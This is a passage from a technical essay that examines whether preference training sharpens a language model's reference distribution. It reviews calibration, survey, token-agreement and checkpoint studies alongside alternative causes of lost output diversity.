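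Suppose the reference policy makes one joke twice as probable as another, and the aligned policy makes it four times as probable. If the jokes have equal true utility, the exponent is 2. But if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the first joke's true utility is higher by 0.07, the exponent is 1 and typicality had no effect. If the second joke's is higher by 0.07, the exponent is 3. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, so they can't determine the exponent alone. The power form can be tested only where answers have equal true utility, or where someone has measured utility separately.

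Ignoring utility biases the estimate in a predictable direction. Suppose true utility rises by $b$ on average for each extra nat of typicality. A regression of the aligned policy's log-probabilities on the reference policy's then has a slope of

$$\gamma+\frac{b}{\beta}=1+\frac{\alpha+b}{\beta}.$$

With $b$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the slope is 2 even if raters have no preference for typical text. The HelpSteer regression has the same problem because of $\kappa$, but here the confounding term is divided by $\beta$.

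Published results allow two partial checks. If answers are one token long and tied, sampling the aligned model at temperature $\gamma$ should restore the reference policy. The aligned model should also rank tied answers in the same order as the reference policy. Changing the temperature never changes the order of single tokens, so a model that fails the ranking check can't pass the temperature check.

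### Calibration and the temperature of 2.5

In an early observation of this kind, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their RLHF models had gender-bias scores very similar to those of an ordinary language model at a lower temperature, according to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, at Anthropic, then tested whether raising the temperature of RLHF models would restore their calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the answer is one token. After RLHF the same models looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

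One temperature worked for all three evaluations, as expected if a single exponent applied. An exponent of 2.5 means $\alpha/\beta$ is 1.5. It would turn a base model's 60% confidence in one of two options into 73%, and 90% into 99.6%.

The options in a multiple-choice question are not tied, however, because one is right and the others are wrong. A reward for correctness can produce nearly the same numbers without any typicality bias. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the first of two options a probability of $p$, and training pays a reward of $R$ for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Among all the questions that look alike to the model, the first option is right a fraction $p$ of the time, so it earns $Rp$ on average and the second earns $R(1-p)$. With an exponent of 1, the aligned model's log-odds for the first option are

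$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{R}{\beta}(2p-1).$$

Near $p=0.5$ this is almost exactly $1+R/(2\beta)$ times the base model's log-odds. With $R/\beta=3$ the multiplier is 2.5.

| Base model's confidence | After a power of 2.5 | After a reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 73% |
| 75% | 94% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

A temperature of 2.5 would nearly repair calibration in both columns. Kadavath and colleagues expected the miscalibration, reasoning that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward. Their result fits the sharpening formula, but it can't show that typicality was the cause.

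It also doesn't show that the higher temperature restored the base model's distribution. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, averaged over many questions, so very different models can be well calibrated. A model that answers every two-way question with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated if it is right half the time. Kadavath and colleagues described their test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

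### Weaker repairs in later chat models

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became a standard citation for the claim that RLHF harms calibration. A loss of calibration alone is weak evidence about the power form, since almost any change to a calibrated model would cause one. Measuring how much of the loss a single temperature can undo is more informative.

Fitting a temperature did not reduce calibration error much for five chat models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested the models on factual questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives the error before and after they fitted a temperature.

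| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.432 → 0.304 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |

The fitted temperature never removed more than a third of the error, and for Claude 1 on TriviaQA the error rose slightly. (The fit minimised a different measure, log loss, so this can happen.)

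Much of the shortfall may come from the method. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. An answer that comes up all ten times gets an estimated probability of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power. A sharply collapsed model is therefore the hardest to correct with this method, even if it follows the formula exactly. The answers were also free text, and a second model grouped them by meaning. The power law holds for the probabilities of individual wordings but not for the probability of a group.

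A separate comparison, of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF, is harder to reconcile with the sharpening model. RLHF generally made the model's confidence less calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When there are two options, raising the probabilities to a power keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it couldn't worsen the separation on its own. A fall in accuracy might have contributed.

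### Surveys and biased coins

Survey questions come closer to a tied set because they have no right answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to answer opinion questions as members of a given group, such as Democrats, and compared the probabilities they gave the answer letters with the group's real answers. The models put too much probability on one or two options. Fitting a temperature cut the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama 3 70B.

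Something is wrong with the Llama fit, so its poor result may not be a failure of the power form. Meister and colleagues chose each temperature to minimise total variation, a distance between distributions that runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A very high temperature makes all the options equally likely, so the best temperature can't do worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.363. Llama scored 0.469 after fitting. On the benchmark's international questions, fitting raised Llama's distance from 0.455 to 0.491, although leaving the temperature at 1 would have kept it at 0.455. These figures therefore understate what rescaling could do for Llama.

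The GPT results have a different weakness. GPT-4's base model isn't public, so the temperatures were fitted to human survey answers. A good fit shows that GPT-4's probabilities were roughly a sharpened version of the survey results. Concluding that they were a sharpened version of GPT-4's reference policy requires assuming that this policy matched the public's answers.

Meister and colleagues also ran a test where the right distribution is known. They told models the bias of a coin and asked for one flip. The probability of heads should equal the stated bias, but the models' probabilities were too concentrated, and a higher temperature reduced the error. When the models wrote 30 flips in a row, the share of heads was much closer to the bias.

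A fixed exponent on whole completions can't explain both the one-flip and the thirty-flip results. If the reference policy's flips are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the flips' probabilities, so raising it to a power sharpens every flip by the same amount. With an exponent of 2.5, a coin with a 70% chance of heads would come up heads 89% of the time, whether the model wrote one flip or thirty.

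An exponent that shrinks with length could explain the difference between one flip and 30. If raters respond to average typicality per token, an exponent of 2.5 for a single token becomes 1.05 for 30 tokens, and heads would come up 71% of the time. But true utility is an equally good explanation, because raters can recognize and reward a model for respecting the coin's bias when they see 30 flips, but not when they see only one.

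### Why the temperature check fails for long answers

Shih and colleagues point out that rescaling each token's probabilities separately is not the same as rescaling the probabilities of whole texts, so even a perfectly sharpened model would fail the temperature check on answers of more than one token. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, an exponent of 2 lowers A's probability from 60% to 18%, and sampling the sharpened model at a temperature of 2 brings it back up only to 32%.

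A fair check would rescale the probabilities of whole answers, which could be done by drawing many completions from the aligned model and weighting each by its probability raised to the power $1/\gamma-1$. In the example, this returns A to exactly 60%. With real models, the weights become extreme because the aligned model almost never produces the answers that need the most extra weight.

The essay *Mode collapse* argues that tuning makes the temperature setting useless because a model's outputs are the same at all temperatures. The sharpening model allows for something close to this. If one answer starts out twice as probable as another and the exponent is 20, the odds after training are about a million to one. At a temperature of 2 they are still about a thousand to one. Only a temperature near 20 would restore the original odds, but at that temperature a long answer would be full of random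 tokens.

A model's output can be as varied as real text and still differ from it. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, September 2026) compared short continuations written by a model with the real continuations in its training corpus. By the paper's entropy measure, the real text contained the equivalent of 339 distinguishable continuations and the model's samples 297. Sampling at a temperature of about 1.9 closed the gap in entropy, but about 7% of the output then fell outside the estimated range of the real text. A second language model also assigned the output lower probability than the real continuations, with an average log loss of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

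This test used OLMo-1B, a base model, so its result is relevant to method but isn't direct evidence about alignment. Two distributions can have equal entropy and still favour different texts, so a temperature that restores an aligned model's entropy doesn't necessarily restore its reference policy. Wu and Farnia propose reweighting samples instead, and 98% of the reweighted output fell within the range of the real text. But its log loss was 3.71, further below the real text's loss than the heated samples' loss was above it. Wu and Farnia count a lower loss as better, which makes sense for judging quality but not for judging how well samples match a distribution.

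Wu and Farnia also found that base models from two other families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were less varied than their training data. Some of the variety missing from an aligned model may already have been missing from its base model, so corpus statistics are a doubtful substitute for a base model's probabilities.

### Naming a US state

Such a substitution matters in the clearest apparent counterexample to the sharpening model, which comes from the paper that proposed the model. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 500 times, and it named only California (95% of the time), Texas (4.8%) and Ohio (0.2%). To estimate how common each state was in pretraining data, they counted state names in RedPajama, a corpus of about 900 million web documents. New York appeared most often, followed by California, Washington and Texas.

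All fifty states are equally good answers, so this prompt is as close to a tied set as real prompts get. If the counts represent the reference policy, sharpening should have made New York the most common answer, but it never appeared. No positive exponent can eliminate the most probable answer in a tied set while keeping the second most probable.

The counts are a poor stand-in for a reference policy, though. The formula uses the probability of each name as an answer to this particular question, whereas the counts include every use of the name. "New York" is also a city and part of a newspaper's name, and "Washington" is also a capital and a president. In addition, RedPajama isn't known to be Claude's training data, and the reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. Zhang and colleagues call the count a proxy and the experiment a proof of concept.

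They nevertheless rely on the same counts elsewhere in the paper. When they asked the model to list every state with a probability, its stated probabilities came close to the counts, and they present this as a sign that such prompts recover what the model learned in pretraining. The match is strong evidence for this only if the counts are a good guide to the base model's distribution. But in that case, direct prompting did not collapse onto the base model's most probable answer, although their theory says it should have.

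The power form could still hold for a suitable reference policy. California appeared about 20 times as often as Texas, so if the reference policy named California one and a half times as often as Texas, the exponent would be about 7.4. New York never appeared in 500 samples, so its probability is probably below 0.6%. With an exponent of 7.4, the reference policy would have to name New York no more than about half as often as California. Comparing the probabilities of all fifty state names in an open base model and its chat version would test the same prediction without a corpus.

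The random-number test by West and Potts compared a base model with its own aligned versions in this way, and 7 remained the most likely number. The ranking therefore stayed the same in the one case with a proper reference model and was reversed in the case that used a proxy.

### Which tokens come first

Comparisons of individual tokens cover far more text, but they don't hold quality fixed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

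Most of the large disagreements between the two models were about style. They often involved tokens such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin refusals and safety warnings. The models mostly agreed on tokens that stated facts. They disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

This high agreement is consistent with sharpening, which would leave the favourite token in place wherever the options are tied, but it is weak evidence because high agreement is easy to achieve. Once a sentence is under way, grammar and context often leave only one sensible next token, and any two competent models will choose it. By the end of an answer, the base model's probability for the chosen token could be close to 1. Lin and colleagues found similarly low rates of large disagreement for two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the agreement isn't specific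 to preference training.

The disagreements don't refute sharpening either. A polite opening or a safety warning may have earned a higher reward, in which case its higher true utility would explain its rise in the ranking. The look-ahead factor can also change which token ranks first, even when every whole answer is equally good. The trained model is also being compared with the base model, but the reference policy was probably a fine-tuned model that had already learned to say "Thank you".

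Small differences between the models at each token also add up to large differences between completions. If the models had an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, they would agree on every token of a 20-token answer only 0.6% of the time. Real agreement isn't independent, but the calculation shows how two models can agree on most tokens and still favour different answers. The study also reported the base model's probability for the chosen token and the KL divergence between the two models at each position, but neither measurement shows whether the gaps between tokens grew by a constant factor.

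### The "Mysteries of mode collapse" debate

Much of the early discussion of sharpening followed *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model often gave nearly all its probability to one highly specific answer where its base model, davinci, spread probability widely. When asked for a random number, it was especially likely to answer 97. The post's original title attributed this behaviour to RLHF.

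Some readers suspected that training had turned the model into something more like an agent with a goal. One commenter proposed a simpler mechanism, in which fine-tuning mostly scales up all the logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Multiplying every logit by $\gamma$ is the same as sampling at temperature $1/\gamma$, so this is the sharpening model applied one token at a time. It explains why the collapse would spread to prompts that no rater saw, since a general tendency to choose the most likely token would apply to every prompt. It also makes the easily checked prediction that 97 was already davinci's most likely number, if only by a little. The commenter acknowledged that fine-tuning also does something more sophisticated, because tuned models avoid some faults that base models show at a temperature of zero.

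Conjecture then learned that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on samples that raters scored highly. Conjecture changed the title and added a correction, but kept the observations.

The correction rules out the KL-penalised objective as the cause in text-davinci-002, but not the raters' preference for typical text. Suppose raters keep each of a model's samples with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, and the model then trains on the samples they kept. Its new distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$. If $r$ includes a typicality term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is raised to the power $1+\alpha$, as it would be under the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$. Training on selected samples can therefore sharpen a model as reinforcement learning can. However,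 OpenAI may have drawn the samples from other models, in which case text-davinci-002 would have copied those models' habits.

The later post argued that RLHF isn't especially to blame for collapse. It reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. Higher entropy would contradict the sharpening model on a tied set, but not in general. For example, if a base model gives a bad answer 80% of the time and two good ones 10% each, removing the bad answer raises the entropy from 0.64 to 0.69 nats.

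A reply to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* questioned its conclusion, citing the change in GPT-4's calibration and the experience of people who asked ChatGPT for poems. ChatGPT kept writing rhymed verse when they had asked for something else, while older models easily produced unrhymed poems. If the older models are a fair guide to ChatGPT's reference policy, rhymed verse started out less probable than unrhymed verse for these requests and ended up more probable. Sharpening can't reverse the order of two answers with equal reward, so either raters rewarded rhyme for its own sake or some other part of training favoured it.

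### What a direct regression would need

The strictest check is to regress an aligned model's log-probabilities on those of its own reference policy. This works best for prompts with a short, closed list of equally good answers, such as the fifty states or the integers from 0 to 10, because the researcher can score every answer under both models without sampling. A sample from the aligned model leaves out most of the answers that training suppressed, and the rare answers that do appear are disproportionately ones to which the aligned model assigns too much probability.

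Each score should cover the whole answer, including the end marker. Otherwise the score for "New York" would include the probability of every longer answer that begins with those words. Separate fits for common and rare answers would show whether the slope is constant. Some curvature wouldn't be surprising, since even training aimed directly at a power distribution did not give a constant slope for individual tokens in the experiment by Potraghloo and colleagues.

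If the base and SFT models are both available, the regression should include both. The sharpening model predicts a slope of 1 for the SFT model and $\alpha/\beta$ for the base model. The first prediction is easier to refute because it has no free parameter. The test is possible with model families such as OLMo and Tülu, whose developers publish the intermediate versions.

Varying $\beta$ would not show whether the sharpening comes from typicality bias or from a link between typicality and quality. The slope without controls is $1+(\alpha+b)/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the excess over 1 in either case. Separating the two explanations requires changing the ratings. A developer could train one copy of a model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs in which the winners are, on average, no more typical than the losers. If typicality bias causes the sharpening, the slope on tied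 answers should fall to about 1 in the second copy.

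## Telling sharpening apart from other causes of lost variety

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even if raters don't prefer typical text, and so can earlier training. Any of the causes below could make a model tell the same joke every time, but they differ in which answers they favour and how they change the model's probabilities.

| Cause | Answers that gain | Trace |
|---|---|---|
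| Typicality bias | Those the reference policy already favours | Log-odds between tied answers all grow by the same factor |
| Majority taste | Those most raters prefer, probable or not | Log-odds shift in line with the raters' votes |
| Lopsided reference policy | None | Odds between tied answers stay the same, and the variety was missing before preference training |
| Reward maximisation without a KL penalty | Whichever good answer is ahead early on | The leader pulls away from the others, and a rerun can have a different leader |
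| Narrow supervised data | Those that resemble the training examples | The loss comes at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the order of answers can change |

### Majority taste

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the reward model reproduces that share exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the general optimum gives

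$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write this as $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. The reference policy keeps an exponent of 1, while the raters' preferences get an exponent of $1/\beta$. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes that exponent 10 to 100. (This assumes that the reward stays on the Bradley-Terry scale.)

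With $\beta=0.1$, a 60/40 split multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the two answers start equally probable, the majority's choice ends up with 98.3% of the probability. The table gives its final share for other splits, also assuming equal starting probabilities.

| Raters' split | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
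| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Majority taste can reverse the probability ranking of two answers, which sharpening can't do on a tied set. Even if the reference policy had made the minority's choice ten times as probable as the majority's, the same 60/40 vote would have given the majority's choice a probability of 85%.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This can be misleading, because a stronger penalty means a smaller exponent, and so less sharpening. They object that a single coefficient controls both how closely the policy follows the reference and how concentrated it is, so a developer can't make the policy less concentrated without also tying it more closely to the reference.

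They also argue that if raters have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy will still use one of them nearly all the time. An exact tie would leave the odds unchanged, but a very small imbalance is enough. At $\beta=0.01$, a 51/49 split makes one synonym 55 times as likely as the other. An error in the reward model could create an imbalance of that size even if the raters were evenly divided.

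Amplifying the majority is sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues, who trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and 40% make a mistake, a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer is better than one that reproduces the split. The lost variety matters when the split reflects real differences in taste or opinion.

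Typicality bias turns out to be a special case of majority taste. Suppose two answers are equally good and the first is $d$ nats more typical. With a typicality weight of $\alpha$, the log-odds of the vote are $\alpha d$, so

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}=e^{\alpha d/\beta}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

In the HelpSteer data, when two equally correct answers differed by one standard deviation in typicality, the more typical one got the higher rating about 59% of the time. A 59/41 preference for any other feature, such as a cheerful ending, would have nearly the same effect on a model, because RLHF amplifies both preferences in the same way. Typicality bias can be identified because the majority's choices follow the reference policy's log-probabilities. Between two equally good answers, this bias multiplies the reference policy's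 odds by those same odds raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, which gives the familiar exponent, $1+\alpha/\beta$.

Some collapsed details are hard to explain by raters' preferences for the details themselves. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member, it often gave the doctor the same name, which is Amelia in both of the examples they print. Few raters would choose between stories by the doctor's name. Sharpening is a good candidate explanation if Amelia was already the most likely name before DPO, but not if another name was more likely, unless "Amelia" tends to come with something that raters did like.

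### A lopsided reference policy

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for cases where an aligned model virtually disregards minority preferences. Low values of $\beta$ are one cause, but they stress another that remains even when $\beta$ is 1 and the reward model is perfect. The optimal policy's odds are then the raters' odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds, so they match the raters' only if the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. If there are two possible answers and 60% of raters prefer the one that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, the aligned policy gives that answer only 1.5% of the time.

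Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model to see how common such imbalances are. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length cause the imbalance.

This shows that a reward at $\beta=1$ has little power to override the reference policy's odds between two exact texts, but not that readers would notice a lack of variety. A model that spreads its output over thousands of short answers and millions of long ones has extreme odds between any short answer and any long one, yet it hardly ever repeats itself.

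*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward, the reference policy, and the type and strength of the penalty together define a target distribution that the model is trained to match. If the target is concentrated, successful training produces a concentrated model, and better exploration only makes that outcome more reliable. The paper shows that weak penalties and equal rewards for all correct answers, both common conditions, typically produce concentrated targets.

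A weak penalty turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, as in the 60/40 example. When two answers earn the same reward, training preserves their relative odds under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces one correct solution 99 times as often as another, training removes the wrong answers but keeps the 99-to-1 ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues also question a popular remedy. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, and researchers often say that the forward version, which averages over the reference policy's answers, preserves variety better. With a forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

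$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged here too. For the 60/40 vote with an even start, the majority's choice gets 89% at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 98.3% under the reverse penalty, and 98.8% at $\beta=0.01$. The forward penalty is gentler, but its target is still concentrated when $\beta$ is small. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the wider family of f-divergences, none of which removes the reference policy's influence.

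This argument leaves the reference policy's exponent at 1 on a tied set, meaning a set of equally good answers. So it can explain why an aligned model is narrow, but not why the model is narrower than its reference policy on that set.

### Maximising reward without a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, so a 51/49 split among raters is enough to eliminate the minority's choice. When several answers share the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good, and the mixture the model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

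Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out that path for an idealised policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

An answer that the model gives more often gets a larger update, so its lead over another answer with the same reward grows. The equation also determines how much it grows. If $w_i$ is the exponential of answer $i$'s score, then $1/w_i-1/w_j$ stays constant as the scores change, for any two answers $i$ and $j$ with equal rewards.

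Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10% for three good answers and 40% for a wrong one. When training has reduced the wrong answer to 0.7%, the good ones are at 76%, 18% and 5%. If training had kept the good answers' relative odds, they would be at about 50%, 33% and 17%.

The good answers keep their order and the gaps between them widen, which looks very much like sharpening, but the gaps don't widen by a constant factor. The odds between the top two answers have grown as if raised to the power of 3.6, and those between the second and third as if raised to the power of 1.7. On a plot of log-probabilities before and after training, the top answer would sit above the line through the others. A researcher who compared only two answers couldn't tell this apart from a typicality bias.

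For answers with equal rewards, Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable under this objective and say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure. The optimum of the penalised objective preserves the odds between equally good answers, and GRPO came close to that optimum in the simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues. The pressure also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because a correct answer's advantage over the average reward goes to zero. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, the idealised policy wouldn't change.

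Chance matters most when the good answers start out equally likely. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues had a policy move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO concentrated most of the probability on one region, even though its objective included an entropy bonus. Sharpening can't cause collapse when the starting probabilities are equal, and a rerun with a different random seed may collapse onto a different answer.

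A reward can also cause collapse even when a researcher designs it to reproduce human variety. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (September 2026), Ziaei had language models answer questions from the World Values Survey in the role of particular respondents, each described in about 60 words. One version of Qwen 3.5 9B trained with GRPO on a reward equal to an answer's frequency among real respondents from the same country. The most common answer always gets the highest reward, so the best strategy is to give it every time. The standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21 times that of real people's answers.

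### Narrow supervised data

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of its examples. If those examples come from one or two other models, a model that fits them well will reproduce any lack of variety in those models' outputs. This can happen without any rater preferences at this stage.

SFT on broad data can have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves that the probability of two independent samples matching differs by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$ between the distribution of the examples, $p$, and the model's distribution, $q$. If the KL divergence is at most 0.01 nats, the model's match probability is therefore within 10 percentage points of the data's.

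The same work tested four small instruction-tuned models on three social surveys. It divided the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data raised that model's ratio to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

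Some instruction-tuned models start out too varied. The two Qwen models wrote solutions to coding problems that were more varied in structure than people's, while the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The median ratios between model and human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards 1.

Over-dispersion of this kind complicates comparisons with a base model, because if the base model was more varied than people are, part of the drop in variety during post-training is a correction. In Ziaei's survey test, the Llama 3.1 70B base model had a spread of 1.22 times the human level, and every post-trained model had a spread below the human level.

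### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of training shows at which stage variety falls. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming and stories. The "Think" line of models reasons at length before answering, and the "Instruct" line answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives average changes in embedding diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

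| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SFT results suggest that the loss of variety depends on the training data. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT restored some variety, reducing the loss relative to the base model to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues present the link with data as a correlation, since the two sets of examples also differed in format and content.

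DPO removed 37% of the diversity that remained after SFT in the Instruct line, but only about 11% in the Think line. A single exponent could account for both results, because the same exponent removes less variety from a model that has already collapsed. Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation. They expect DPO's updates to be small when the preferred and rejected answers are both close to the model's usual one.

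Human typicality bias probably didn't directly cause these losses, though, because human raters were not the main source of the preferences. Many of the pairs came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and the Instruct line also used pairs judged by GPT models. This data could still be biased towards typical text, but HelpSteer's estimate of how strongly people prefer such text wouldn't apply.

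On a story-writing task, answers became less varied in meaning but more varied in wording between the base model and the final Think model. Embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while an index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Sharpening alone should do something closer to the reverse, because it works against ideas that are spread over many wordings. But the index also falls when a single answer repeats itself, which base models often do at low temperatures, so some of the increase may reflect less repetition rather than a wider choice of phrasing.

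Part of the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers, and the share varied by task. When only correct answers were counted, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, compared with under 10% on HumanEval. Embeddings may understate how much the code narrowed. On a measure of structural difference between programs, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions scored 0.53 and the base model's correct MBPP solutions scored 0.89, though this is a loose comparison because the problem sets differ. Stories have no answer key, so their loss can't be split this way. An AI judge preferred each final model's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so the fall in story diversity came with a large change in quality.

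The reinforcement learning stage used automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty. The exponent in the sharpening formula is undefined without that penalty, so this stage can't test the formula. It is better evidence about reward maximisation, but the results are mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct line lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, the kind of loss that Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts. But the Think line gained a little diversity when averaged over all tasks.

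The models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of their diversity, but this may be because they changed less than the models trained with the full pipeline. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave variety intact, but it might not if it improved the model as much as the full pipeline did.

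Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the format of the Think models' output caused the loss of diversity, by making the models answer without reasoning first. They conclude that this never restored diversity, and that the narrowing is in the model's weights. On most tasks other than summarisation, diversity hardly changed, which supports their view. But when summarising Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. Much of this extra variety may have come from bad summaries, since their quality fell sharply on at least one of these tasks.

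All these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens every model's next-token probabilities by an exponent of 1.67 on top of any effect of training. The loss of variety at each stage might be different at a temperature of 1.

### Tülu 3 on poems and surveys

The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 shows the same order of losses in writing poems. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of poems from successive checkpoints and found 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO a further 22%, close to the 23% that DPO removed from Olmo 3's Instruct line.

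Ziaei's survey test covered the same stages of Tülu 3 but gave a different result for DPO. The spread of the model's answers, relative to that of real people's answers, was 1.22 for the base model, 0.59 after SFT, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after the final stage of reinforcement learning. SFT again had the largest effect, but DPO slightly increased the spread.

The poem test samples several answers to one prompt, whereas Ziaei took the model's most probable answer for each simulated respondent and measured the spread across respondents. Sharpening never changes which one-token answer is most probable, so it can't affect this spread. The fall from 1.22 to 0.59 must therefore have another cause, such as a change in which answers the model favours for different kinds of people. The prompt format could also account for some of the fall, since the base model received plain text and the others received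 a chat.

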